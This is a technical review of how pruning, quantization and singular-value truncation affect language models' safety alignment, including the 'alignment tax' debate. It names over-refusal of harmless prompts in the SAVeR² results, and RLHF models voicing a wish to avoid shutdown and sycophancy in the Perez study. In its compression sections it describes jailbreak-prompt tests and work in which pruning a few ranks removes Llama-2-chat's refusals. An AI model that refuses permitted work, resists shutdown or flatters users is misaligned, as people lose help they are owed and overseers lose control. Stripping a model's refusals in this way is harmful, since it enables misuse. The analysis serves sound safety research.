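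The researchers wrote 225 harmful tasks and placed each in ten jailbreak prompts, which use role-play and similar devices to get a model to comply. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 sorted the 2,250 replies into refusals, failed attempts and successful answers. Failed attempts counted as jailbreaks, so nonsense replies could not improve a pruned model's score.

Llama-2-chat refused more often as pruning increased to 20%, with an average gain of 8.5% across the five task categories. At 30%, it refused less often than before pruning. Vicuna improved moderately, while Mistral, which refused least to begin with, hardly changed. Pruning only the attention layers worked better than pruning only the feed-forward layers or all layers.

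Pruning at the 20% setting lowered Llama-2-chat's scores on standard tests only slightly. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, and its score on school arithmetic fell from 19.7% to 18.2%. At 30%, its arithmetic score was down to 15.5%.

Hasan and colleagues argue that pruning acts as a regulariser, removing details the model has fitted too closely to its training data. In the pruned model, the words of the harmful task attended more to one another and less to the surrounding jailbreak text. This effect also peaked at 20% pruning, which fits their explanation, but matching peaks across a handful of pruning levels are weak evidence of cause. The pruned model may instead have become worse at following elaborate role-play instructions. The standard tests would probably miss this, since most are multiple choice, and they would also miss any increase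 in refusals of harmless requests.

The other tests add little support. The unpruned model refused 5,699 of 5,720 prompts built from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, so pruning had almost no room to improve on it. The version pruned by 20% refused 5,706. An automated attack on ten requests succeeded four times against the unpruned model, never against the version pruned by 30%, and four times against the version pruned by 40%. The researchers report a p-value of 0.03 for the 30% result, but an exact test on the same counts gives about 0.09. They also compared four pruning levels, which makes a chance difference more likely.

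The main result still counts against the idea that alignment is stored in low-magnitude weights. Wanda tends to remove small weights, so if refusal depended mainly on them, pruning a fifth of the attention layers' weights should have weakened it. The reversal at 30% shows that the safe range was narrow in this model.

### Pruning compared with quantization

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) pruned much more heavily and compared the results with quantization, which rounds every weight slightly so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Pruning deletes some weights and usually leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers tested three models with 13 billion weights: Llama-2-chat, the Llama 2 base model, which has no alignment training, and Vicuna, which has instruction tuning but no RLHF.

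For pruning, the researchers removed two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some hardware can run faster. They chose which weights to remove using either size alone, Wanda or SparseGPT. They then ran MMLU and DecodingTrust, a benchmark that scores eight aspects of trustworthiness from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in points for the four most relevant scores, and a negative number always means a worse result.

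| Model | Pruned by | MMLU | Ethics | Toxicity | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | Size | −19.2 | −40.2 | −31.6 | −22.3 |
| Llama-2-chat | Wanda | −17.9 | −31.8 | −31.7 | −5.0 |
| Llama-2-chat | SparseGPT | −13.3 | −14.8 | −10.2 | −10.6 |
| Llama 2 base | Size | −25.8 | −22.9 | −4.2 | +25.7 |
| Llama 2 base | Wanda | −21.0 | −17.8 | +3.4 | +39.7 |
| Llama 2 base | SparseGPT | −18.1 | −13.0 | +4.4 | +3.7 |

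The chat model's toxicity and stereotype scores fell under every method, while the base model's mostly rose. This is roughly what one would expect if pruning removed something that alignment training had added. But the chat model also lost 13 to 19 points on MMLU, so the damage was heavy and general. SparseGPT did the least harm to MMLU and also to ethics and toxicity. Vicuna doesn't follow the pattern either, since its toxicity score improved by 9 to 12 points under all three methods.

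Quantization to 8 bits, which saves as much memory as removing half the weights, changed the chat model's scores by less than three points. At 4 bits, none of its scores worsened by more than five points. Rounding to 4 bits allows only 16 values, so many of the weights nearest zero become exactly zero. The chat model kept its scores anyway, which is some further evidence against a special role for the smallest weights, though both quantization methods take steps to limit the damage from rounding.

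At 3 bits, the results depended on the quantization method. With GPTQ, which rounds weights layer by layer, the chat model's score fell about 50 points on toxicity but only about 8 on MMLU. It answered 80% of the toxicity prompts, while the versions with more bits had answered between 10% and 60%. Hong and colleagues also tested the model on multi-turn conversation, where its score fell from 7.00 to 2.89 out of 10. It had largely lost the ability to follow instructions, including the standing instruction to avoid toxic content, so the toxicity and MMLU scores alone don't show a selective loss of alignment. AWQ, which protects the weights that matter most to the layer's activations, kept the conversation score at 6.42 and avoided the large drop in the toxicity score.

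In July 2024, Xu and colleagues also found that quantization did less harm than pruning. They compared two versions of Tülu-2-13B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on instructions, each compressed by half. The quantized version scored 55.6% on TruthfulQA and the pruned one 44.4%. The gap was smaller on MMLU, where the quantized version scored 56.7% and the pruned one 51.3%.

The amount of pruning explains some of the difference between the gain that Hasan and colleagues saw at 20% and the losses that Hong and colleagues saw at 50%. It can't explain all of the difference, because Wei and colleagues deleted more than half the weights of Llama-2-chat and saw almost no loss of refusal under normal conditions. They had scored the weights on refusals of harmful requests, so the pruning spared the weights that refusal depends on, while Hong and colleagues calibrated on general web text. The models and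 tests also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the concern that ordinary calibration text can make the weights behind refusal look unimportant.

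## October 2024: the proposal that alignment relies on small singular values

In October 2024, Max Staats, Matthias Thamm and Bernd Rosenow, physicists at Leipzig, proposed a single explanation for both compression results. Hsu and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT before truncating it, while Sharma and colleagues had truncated models and tested them without fine-tuning. Staats and colleagues argued that fine-tuning makes the small singular directions important. Since alignment training is a kind of fine-tuning, they suggested that removing these directions from an aligned model might remove its alignment.

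The proposal partly reversed the researchers' earlier approach. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) had introduced an algorithm that removes small singular values as noise and shrinks the large ones, which was meant to make networks generalise better. Both papers rely on random matrix theory, which predicts the statistics of large matrices filled with random numbers.

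### A matrix that has learned nothing

Before training, a weight matrix contains only random numbers. Random matrix theory describes that starting point precisely enough to show how far a trained matrix has moved away from it. The result that matters most here is the Marchenko–Pastur law of 1967. Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and let its entries be independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, its singular values lie almost entirely between two edges:

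σ₋ = s(√n − √m) and σ₊ = s(√n + √m)

Between the edges, the density of singular values at σ is

P(σ) = √((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / (πms²σ)

and outside them it is zero. A matrix with more rows than columns has the same singular values as its transpose, so for such a matrix m and n simply swap places.

BERT's up-projection matrix is 3,072 by 768, and √3,072 is twice √768, so the upper edge is three times the lower one. With s = 1/√3,072, the edges are 0.5 and 1.5, and a singular value of 3 or 0.2 would be a sign that training had changed the matrix. Staats and colleagues treat agreement with the curve as evidence of randomness and departures from it as evidence of learning.

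In a square matrix, the two square roots cancel, so the lower edge is zero. A random square matrix has some singular values very close to zero, so no value is too small to be noise. The law can therefore be used to detect learning only among the large values.

Drawing the curve also requires a value for s. Training usually includes regularisation, which steadily shrinks the weights. Where the gradients are negligible, a matrix that starts as W₀ becomes e^(−λt)W₀ after time t, where λ is the strength of the regularisation. Every singular value shrinks by the same factor, so the distribution keeps its shape but shrinks in scale. Some of the Llama matrices had shrunk a great deal, so Staats and colleagues estimated s from the trained matrix itself.

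This choice makes values near the lower edge hard to interpret. Suppose a few large learned values account for a fifth of the sum of the squared singular values, which equals the sum of the squared entries. The estimate of s is then about 12% too high for the random part of the matrix. In a matrix shaped like BERT's up-projection, this would move the lower edge from 0.5 to 0.56, and some random values would fall below it. A singular value just under the lower edge is therefore weak evidence of learning unless something else about that direction looks unusual.

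### Comparing the weights with the data

Staats and colleagues looked for that further evidence in the vectors that a layer receives as the model reads text. They ran text from Wikipedia articles or from books through each model and calculated the covariance matrix of the inputs x to a layer:

F = average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ

where x̄ is the mean input. The eigenvectors f₁, f₂ and so on of F are directions at right angles to each other along which the inputs vary without being correlated, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along fⱼ. If training has adapted a weight matrix to the data, some of its input directions vₖ should line up with some of these eigenvectors. The overlap of direction k is its best match:

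Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ)

A perfect match gives an overlap of one. Even an unrelated direction has an overlap above zero, because the overlap is the largest of many dot products. For a random direction, the overlap is typically a little over 0.1 in 768 dimensions, the width of BERT's vectors, and about 0.06 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. Staats and colleagues found overlaps above 0.5 in BERT, far more than chance would produce, but a direction with an overlap of 0.5 has only a quarter of its squared length along the matching eigenvector.

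The measure doesn't use the eigenvalues, so a singular direction that matches an eigenvector scores highly even if the inputs barely vary along it. A high overlap therefore shows that a direction is related to the data, but not that the model depends on it.

### Where the models depart from randomness

The three models were BERT, Pythia-410M, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has had no alignment training. Pythia-410M is a text-generating model with 410 million weights, and its developers released copies saved throughout its pretraining. For block 10 of Pythia and Llama, the table shows where singular values fell outside the Marchenko–Pastur edges and their directions overlapped strongly with the data.

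| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Large end | Large end |
| Key | Large end | Both ends |
| Value | Large end | Both ends |
| Attention output | Neither end | Neither end |
| Gate | No such matrix | Both ends |
| Up-projection | Both ends | Both ends |
| Down-projection | Both ends | No small outliers, little overlap |

BERT's up-projection in block 10 also had outliers at both ends of its singular value spectrum, with overlaps above 0.5 at the ends and much lower in between. BERT's query and key matrices had singular values above 3, while those of a random matrix of the same shape and scale would not exceed 2. The singular values of its value and attention-output matrices stayed below 2.5.

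The shapes of the matrices explain part of this pattern. Pythia's attention matrices and Llama's query and attention-output matrices are square, so they could not have had singular values below the lower edge. Of the seven rectangular matrices in the table, all but Llama's down-projection had small outliers. Staats and colleagues suspect that the down-projection's position after the gate makes some of its weights redundant, but they did not test this.

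In saved copies of Pythia from the start of pretraining, no singular directions overlapped with the data. After 1,000 training steps, the strongest directions of every type of matrix had begun to overlap with it. The attention-output matrix later lost most of its overlap, while the query, key and value matrices gained more. In the feed-forward matrices, the overlap of the smallest singular directions increased only late in pretraining, most of all in the up-projection.

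Staats and colleagues connect this delay with fine-tuning, suggesting that the small directions take up more sophisticated concepts, which a model learns late. The timing is suggestive, but all of this happened during pretraining, so such a model's small singular directions already contain something learned from ordinary text before fine-tuning begins.

### How a weak direction can matter

A direction with a small singular value can still carry much of a layer's output if the inputs vary strongly along it. The part of the output that comes from direction i is σᵢ(vᵢ·x)uᵢ, and its variance over many inputs, which one can think of as its energy, is

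σᵢ² × (variance of the inputs along vᵢ) = σᵢ²vᵢᵀFvᵢ

Because the uᵢ are at right angles to each other, these energies add up to the total variance of the output. Suppose a matrix has two directions with singular values 10 and 1, and the inputs have variance 0.01 along the stronger direction and 4 along the weaker one. The stronger direction contributes 10² × 0.01 = 1 to the output's variance, and the weaker one contributes 1² × 4 = 4. Truncating the matrix to one direction would keep the stronger one and lose 80% of the output's variance.

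The overlap measure is useful here even though it ignores the eigenvalues. If vᵢ matches an eigenvector exactly, the variance along vᵢ is that eigenvector's eigenvalue, λⱼ, and the energy is σᵢ²λⱼ. To tell whether a weak direction with high overlap matters, one would check the size of the matching eigenvector's eigenvalue. If it is small, the direction receives little signal and contributes almost nothing.

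A direction's energy is an imperfect guide to its importance, because later layers may be insensitive to a large variation in the output or very sensitive to a small one. The surest way to find out whether a direction matters is to remove it and test the model.

### Removing a tenth of the singular values at a time

Staats and colleagues next removed the singular values one tenth at a time and, in Pythia, measured the damage by perplexity. Removing values outside the Marchenko–Pastur edges, including the smallest ones in some matrices, raised perplexity more than removing values from the middle of the range. Pythia had only been pretrained, so fine-tuning can't explain why its smallest values mattered.

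For BERT, they used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. They fine-tuned the model five times, with a different random seed for the new classification layer each time, and the average accuracy was 73.6%. About 62% of the answers in BoolQ are yes, so a model that always answered yes would score only 11 or 12 points lower. They then removed one decile of the singular values from one type of matrix in every layer.

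The largest singular values mattered most in every type of matrix. In the up-projection, removing the smallest decile also caused a large drop in accuracy. The weakest directions looked least random in this matrix on a test from the group's earlier work. That test checks whether the entries of a singular vector look like draws from a normal distribution, as they do in a random matrix.

BERT's key matrices also looked less random at the small end of their singular values, but removing the smallest tenth had no significant effect on BoolQ. It did lower performance on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. So the importance of the small singular values depended on the task, even within one type of matrix. The effect on one task is therefore a poor guide to the effect on another, especially on refusing harmful requests, which differs from BoolQ much more than WiC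 does.

A separate experiment shows that part of a matrix can look random and still be needed. Staats and colleagues trained two small networks to classify images into ten categories. In one, they froze the first two layers at their random starting values. The ordinary network was right 53.5% of the time and the partly frozen one 46%. The researchers then deleted singular values adding up to 80% of the total in the first two layers of each network. The ordinary network still scored 50%, but the partly frozen one did no better than random guessing.

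The later layers had learned to use the output of those frozen, untrained layers, including its random details, and could no longer do so after truncation changed it. A network can therefore depend heavily on singular directions that training never altered.

### Truncating before and after fine-tuning

The experiment behind the claim about fine-tuning used BERT and BoolQ again, but removed a decile of singular values from all the matrices at once, except the embeddings, which turn words into vectors. Staats and colleagues tried truncating the pretrained model before fine-tuning it, and truncating it after fine-tuning with no further training. They ran both versions with five random seeds.

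Removing the largest decile of singular values caused a large drop in accuracy, whether it was done before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest decile before fine-tuning changed the final accuracy by no more than the variation between seeds, but removing it after fine-tuning lowered accuracy significantly. Staats and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly affects the smallest singular values and their directions.

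The researchers got a similar result when they compressed the model by removing parts of the signal passing between layers instead of truncating the weights. They grouped these parts by how much the activations varied along each direction. Removing the lowest-variance group did no noticeable harm if they fine-tuned the model afterwards, but if they had fine-tuned it beforehand, it did more harm than removing any one of three of the higher-variance groups. Large input variance can't explain this, since these directions had the least. The fine-tuned model evidently depended on some weak signals, whether weakness was measured in the weights or in the activations.

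The difference between the two orders does not establish where fine-tuning stored anything, because only the model truncated first had a full round of training afterward in which to recover. Hsu and colleagues had already found that further training restored most of what truncation destroyed in BERT, even after they had removed two-thirds of the directions. A second round of fine-tuning after the late truncation would have given both models a chance to recover.

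Lack of recovery time doesn't fully explain the results, because it should make late truncation look worse for every decile, yet removing the smallest decile did more damage than removing several of the larger ones. Something in the smallest directions did matter to the fine-tuned model. A little algebra shows why the experiment can't determine whether fine-tuning put it there or it was already there after pretraining.

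Let P be the projection onto the input directions in the smallest decile of the fine-tuned matrix W. Truncation removes WP. Since W = W₀ + ΔW,

WP = W₀P + ΔWP

The first term is what the pretrained matrix did with inputs along those directions, and the second is what fine-tuning added. Staats and colleagues measured the effect of removing both together. Subtracting only ΔWP would restore the matrix's pretrained behaviour on those directions without changing the rest. If accuracy then fell as much as it does after full truncation, the drop would be due to losing the update, whereas if it hardly fell, the drop after full truncation would be due to losing the pretrained part.

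The frozen image network illustrates a third possibility. Suppose a matrix diag(10, 0.1) passes two features to a second layer, which gives the weaker one a weight of zero. Fine-tuning changes only the second layer, raising that weight to 50. Truncating the weak direction of the first matrix then destroys the new behaviour. If truncation comes first, fine-tuning can rebuild the missing direction or learn the behaviour another way. This reproduces the BoolQ pattern without any update to the small directions of the truncated matrix.

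The Pythia results suggest that much of the important content was there before fine-tuning. They come from measuring the perplexity of a truncated model without retraining it, which is close to the control that the BERT experiment lacks, and the smallest decile of singular values in some matrices already mattered. Because the model and the test are both different, the results don't rule out that fine-tuning also contributed in BERT.

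Staats and colleagues did compare BERT's weights before and after fine-tuning, which is more direct evidence. The singular values hardly changed in the three matrices they show. Their test of randomness in the singular vectors also gave nearly the same results, with slight changes for the small and intermediate singular values and almost none for the largest. They take this to suggest that fine-tuning may happen in directions other than the strongest.

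An update that doesn't specifically target weak directions could produce the same pattern, because singular vectors with similar singular values rotate easily. For example, adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of the matrix diag(1, 0.99) turns its singular vectors by about 32 degrees. The same change to diag(10, 1) turns them by less than a tenth of a degree. The largest singular values of a trained matrix tend to be far apart, while the others lie close together, so even a random update would disturb the weaker vectors more. Showing that fine-tuning specifically targets weak directions would require comparing the real update with a random one of the same size.

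### Longer fine-tuning of DistilBERT

A small follow-up project suggests that the effect also depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning* reports the effect of removing singular values from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after fine-tuning on GLUE tasks of varying complexity. The small values were essential for the more complex tasks early in fine-tuning but became less important as training continued. The ones that mattered were mostly in the early feed-forward layers.

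The location fits the harm Sharma and colleagues saw from truncating GPT-J's early layers. The fading is harder to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning stores its results in the small singular directions. If it did, one might expect a model's dependence on those directions to hold steady or grow during training. Perhaps longer training strengthens the directions a task needs until they are no longer among the smallest. Or the model may learn to do the task in several ways, so that losing the weak directions harms it less.

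Either account would matter for chat models, since developers usually train them on far more than BoolQ's roughly 9,400 examples. The project set out to study alignment, but GLUE tests language understanding and includes no harmful requests. Both the fading and the original BoolQ result therefore concern ordinary task training in a small encoder.

### From BoolQ to alignment

The argument extends the BERT result to alignment as follows. Removing the smallest singular values hurts BERT after fine-tuning but not before, so fine-tuning must have stored something important in them. Alignment training is also fine-tuning, so it should store its effects there too. Removing the smallest singular values from an aligned model should therefore damage its alignment.

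Staats and colleagues presented the claim about alignment as tentative. In the body of the paper, they wrote that they "speculate" about the effect on aligned models, and that the smaller singular values encode fine-tuning "and potentially alignment". They also saw a possible link with the gains that Sharma and colleagues had reported, citing 2022 work by Perez and colleagues on the drawbacks of alignment.

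The experiments included no aligned model. The group truncated BERT and Pythia, neither of which has had alignment training, and examined the weights of the base version of Llama. They did not measure refusal, toxicity or any other safety behaviour. Meta had released an instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B with the base model, so the group could have tested the proposal directly by removing the smallest decile of singular values from the tuned version, then measuring its refusals of harmful and harmless prompts and its performance on ordinary tasks.

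BoolQ fine-tuning is also a weak stand-in for alignment training. It adds a new classification layer to BERT and adjusts the whole network to produce one of two labels. A chat model still writes text one word at a time during alignment, and even the supervised stage, which is closest to ordinary fine-tuning, teaches it to write whole answers. RLHF also penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier answers. The two kinds of training may well change different parts of the weights.

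Even if the inference were otherwise right, it would not show that pruning could remove a model's alignment and leave its abilities mostly intact. For that, refusal would have to depend on the small singular directions more than general language ability does. The Pythia results count against this, since removing the smallest singular values from some matrices made an ordinary pretrained model worse at predicting text. An aligned model that lost the same directions might refuse less, but it would probably also write less well, so it would be hard to tell whether it refused less because it had lost its alignment or because of general damage.

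The prediction also concerns only the singular directions of W. The earlier experiments on Llama-2-chat removed individual weights or directions of a layer's output, so they neither confirmed nor refuted it.

### How the claim changed between versions

Staats and colleagues posted the first version of the paper on 23 October 2024 and a revision on 13 February 2025. They added Pythia in the revision, and in its abstract they warn that removing small singular values from an aligned transformer "may compromise model alignment". Rosenow, Staats and Thamm gave the same warning in the abstract of a talk they prepared for a 2025 meeting of the American Physical Society, citing the October version.

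By May 2025, the abstract no longer included the warning. In the description of a code archive published that month, Staats and colleagues wrote instead that after fine-tuning the smallest singular values "can even be the third most important decile". They also announced a linear random-matrix model to explain how directions with small singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

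In the abstract of the version published at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, Staats and colleagues similarly emphasise that singular values at both ends of the spectrum depart from randomness, and that removing those values raises perplexity far more than removing others. They write that after a model is fine-tuned, the smallest tenth of its singular values "can be the third most influential" of the ten groups. They present the work as guidance for compression based on singular values, and the abstract does not mention alignment.

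The group may still think the idea is plausible, since dropping a sentence from an abstract is not a retraction. But the later wording is closer to what the experiments measured. The directions that truncation would discard first ranked third out of ten deciles, which is surprising and gives anyone compressing a fine-tuned model a good reason to check them. Two other deciles still mattered more, which is hard to reconcile with the February abstract's claim that fine-tuning refines a model "primarily" in its small singular values.

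## Does alignment training cost task performance, and does removing it win the performance back?

Staats and colleagues suggested that lost alignment might explain why truncation sometimes improves a model. If alignment training lowers scores on reasoning tasks, removing the directions that store alignment could raise them again. This can't explain the gains in GPT-J and RoBERTa, which were never aligned, but it could still explain gains in chat models. That depends first on how much alignment training lowers performance.

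### Defining the tax

The alignment tax is the task performance a model loses because of alignment training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's weights before and after safety training. A negative tax is a gain. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, count only losses and set any gain to zero. Averaging that version over several tests can be misleading. A gain of two points on one test and a loss of two on another give an average tax of one point, although the model is no worse overall.

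The measured performance loss also depends on which model the aligned one is compared with. Some researchers use the pretrained model, while others use one already trained to follow instructions or to reason. Comparisons with these later models leave out any performance lost during earlier fine-tuning.

### Early measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested a very mild form of alignment, a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. The prompt lowered smaller models' scores on two sets of Python problems but raised the scores of models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights. On Lambada, which asks for the last word of a passage, models of every size did slightly worse with the prompt, though changes in formatting had a much larger effect.

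A prompt doesn't change the weights, so any drop in task performance it causes can't be stored in a singular direction, small or large. Some of the drop from alignment training could likewise come from a change in how the model treats a question rather than a loss of ability.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much RLHF reduced task performance in InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. The table gives scores for the largest model (175 billion weights) with worked examples in the prompt.

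| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers in a passage) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE (whether one statement follows from another) | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

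Plain RLHF lowered four of the five scores, two of them by more than 13 points. Ouyang and colleagues then combined the reward updates with ordinary training on GPT-3's pretraining text. This recovered most of the lost performance, and human raters liked the model's answers about as much as before. Strengthening the penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to what they were before RLHF worked less well. In the smallest model, even a hundredfold increase did not remove the losses.

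The DROP results also depend on the prompt. Without worked examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the model trained with the pretraining mix scored 15.2, a loss of almost half. With four example passages in the prompt, the gap shrank to two points. The model had evidently kept most of the ability but needed examples to use it.

Alignment training sometimes hurt larger models more. After plain RLHF, the SQuADv2 score fell by about 11 points in the model with 1.3 billion weights, 10 in the one with 6 billion and 18 in the largest. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the opposite trend for another family of models. The small ones got much worse, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved when prompts had no worked examples and did as well as before when they did. The training recipes and tests differed, so size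 alone doesn't determine how much performance a model loses.

### Reasoning models

The largest recent losses come from models trained to reason at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned three such models, each with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. It used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which put the same short reasoning before every refusal, and SafeChain, which included long reasoning. The table gives the percentage of graduate-level science questions in GPQA that each model answered correctly and the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

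| Model | Safety data | GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 58.6 → 35.4 | 60.4 → 0.8 |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 58.6 → 51.5 | 60.4 → 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | 55.6 → 40.4 | 50.7 → 6.3 |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 55.6 → 54.6 | 50.7 → 42.1 |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 49.5 → 34.9 | 29.5 → 1.2 |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 49.5 → 41.4 | 29.5 → 30.5 |

DirectRefusal lowered the s1.1 model's average accuracy on GPQA and two mathematics tests from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the 40.8% its parent model had scored before any reasoning training. Learning to refuse probably explains only part of the drop. Five passes through the same short piece of reasoning may also have trained the model to end its reasoning early. Training on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much that contributed.

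The LIMO model lost eight points on GPQA after training on SafeChain, yet gave harmful answers about as often as before. At least some of the drop therefore comes from fine-tuning itself and not from the alignment it produces.

The capability losses from the two datasets are also hard to compare, because DirectRefusal made the models much safer than SafeChain did. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) proposes measuring the capability lost when a model reaches a fixed safety target, which would make such comparisons fairer.

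### Measurements from 2026

Sun and colleagues compared several kinds of safety training on reasoning models of three sizes, using the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Six existing or simpler methods lowered the average from 73.4 to between 64.4 and 73.1 in the 14-billion-weight model, and from 65.5 to between 60.0 and 63.9 in the 7-billion-weight model. The 1.5-billion-weight model lost at most 2.5 points, and one method left its average unchanged.

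Their own method, SAVeR², raised the average score of the smallest of these models by 1.5 points and that of the largest by 0.5, but lowered the average of the model with 7 billion weights by 0.7. In a much larger model with 671 billion weights, the MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. SAVeR² also trains on mathematics and coding problems, so safety training may not have caused any of the gains.

These averages don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% of harmless prompts that superficially resembled harmful ones. After SAVeR² without training on such prompts, it refused 48%. This appears to be the same version whose general average fell by only 0.7 points, since its safety scores match. Adding harmless prompts to the training lowered the refusal rate to 22%. A model can therefore become much less useful to people asking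 innocent questions about sensitive subjects while its benchmark scores hardly change.

In *R-Align* (2026), RLHF raised Qwen3-8B's average score but often lowered its scores in science, mathematics and coding. Even with an improved method, its score fell from 77.6 to 75.4 on one year of a mathematics competition and from 67.6 to 64.2 on another. *SafeSteer* (2026) reports safety training with no loss of task performance. Part of its evidence is that the model's internal activations on 300 general prompts, reduced to two dimensions, nearly coincide before and after training. That reduction could hide differences in the other dimensions.

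Alignment training can lower task performance a lot, lower it very little or even raise it, depending on the model, the data and the test. Researchers therefore have to measure how much performance a chat model lost to alignment training before they can attribute an improvement to reversing that loss.

### What Perez and colleagues measured

Staats and colleagues cite *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues, for the claim that alignment can harm reasoning, but that study is mostly about other topics. Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions, then used them to test models of different sizes and with different amounts of RLHF. The questions covered political and ethical views, personality, attitudes to being shut down, and sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe.

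They did find that more RLHF could make models worse, but by "worse" they meant that the models expressed stronger political views and a greater desire to avoid being shut down. Larger models were also more sycophantic, and RLHF did not eliminate the sycophancy. Sycophancy could lower a test score if the question included the user's mistaken opinion, but the sycophancy tests measured whether the model's answers about politics, philosophy and language research followed the user's stated views.

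The study therefore supports the claim that alignment training can have unwanted effects, but offers little support for the narrower claim about reasoning. The InstructGPT results would have been a better citation, although they too are mostly about reading and translation.

### Why a score might rise after pruning

If a chat model does better on a benchmark after pruning, lost alignment is one possible explanation. There are others, and they make different predictions.

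| Explanation | Refusal of harmful prompts | Models without alignment training |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning removed noise or unhelpful habits | No particular change | They improve too |
| The researchers chose the best of many settings | No particular change | They improve too, but less on new questions |
| The model refuses fewer harmless questions | May stay the same | They do not improve |
| The model lost its alignment | Falls | They do not improve |

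Choosing the best of many pruning settings can produce a large gain by luck. Suppose pruning changes whether the model is right on 20 of 200 validation questions, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. The typical net change in accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points. Sreeram and colleagues counted 504 possible settings for a model with 28 layers. If the results of those settings were independent, the best one would be expected to gain nearly seven points by luck. Neighbouring settings give similar results, so the real figure would be lower. Sharma and colleagues guarded against this by reporting scores on questions they had not used to choose the setting.

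Over-refusal is a less likely explanation for lost performance on ordinary benchmarks, which contain few questions that sound dangerous. The SAVeR² results suggest that it matters little there. It could matter more on tests about medicine, crime or computer security, and counting the refusals among a model's wrong answers would show whether it does.

If pruning raises a chat model's score only by undoing alignment training, it should recover about as much performance as that training removed, because a complete reversal would return the model to its earlier score. A partial reversal might do slightly better, since some scores rise early in alignment training before falling. But a pruned chat model that clearly outperformed its own base model would need another explanation. Where alignment training had raised a score, undoing it should lower that score.

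Sharma and colleagues' results fit the first explanation best, since GPT-J, the model that gained most, had lost no performance to alignment training. Chen and colleagues note that on many datasets the best setting kept less than a fifth of a matrix's rank. That removes far more than the smallest tenth of the singular directions, so even a gain in an aligned model would not show that the smallest tenth had held its alignment.

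The proposal by Staats and colleagues also has an internal tension. They hold that truncation did no harm in Sharma and colleagues' tests because the models had no additional fine-tuning. But alignment training is itself fine-tuning, so if that explanation is right, truncation can't have helped by removing alignment training.

Wei and colleagues came closer to a direct test, although they were studying safety rather than the alignment tax. Removing a few ranks from each weight matrix of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat ended most of its refusals but hardly changed its average task accuracy. Without the base model's score on the same tests, we can't tell how much accuracy there was to recover.

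A better test would be to prune the same directions in a chat model and its base model, then measure both models' task scores and how often they refuse harmful and harmless prompts. Lost alignment would be the likely explanation for a higher task score only if the chat model's score alone rose, it rose by no more than alignment training had lowered it, and the chat model refused fewer harmful prompts. Pruning random directions in the chat model would show whether the choice of directions mattered.

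### Reducing the tax without removing the alignment

If researchers can reverse the loss in task performance and keep the alignment, the two are at least partly separable. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) tried several ways of doing this in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, using OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-weight model they had already trained to follow instructions. To align it, they repeatedly sampled several answers, kept the one a reward model scored highest and fine-tuned on it. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

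Stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and using low-rank adaptation all reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights from before and after RLHF:

θ_α = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ = θ₀ + α(θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the model before RLHF, θ is the model after it, and α is between 0 and 1. Each averaged weight matrix is W₀ + αΔW, so averaging multiplies every singular value of the update ΔW by α, in strong and weak directions alike.

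Its success does not show that alignment and the loss in task performance occupy different parts of the weights. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which alignment training moves from 0 to 1, with task error w² and alignment error (1 − w)². Setting w to 0.5 keeps three-quarters of the alignment gain with only a quarter of the increase in task error, even though both depend on the same weight. This happens because task error rises slowly near w = 0 and alignment error falls slowly near w = 1.

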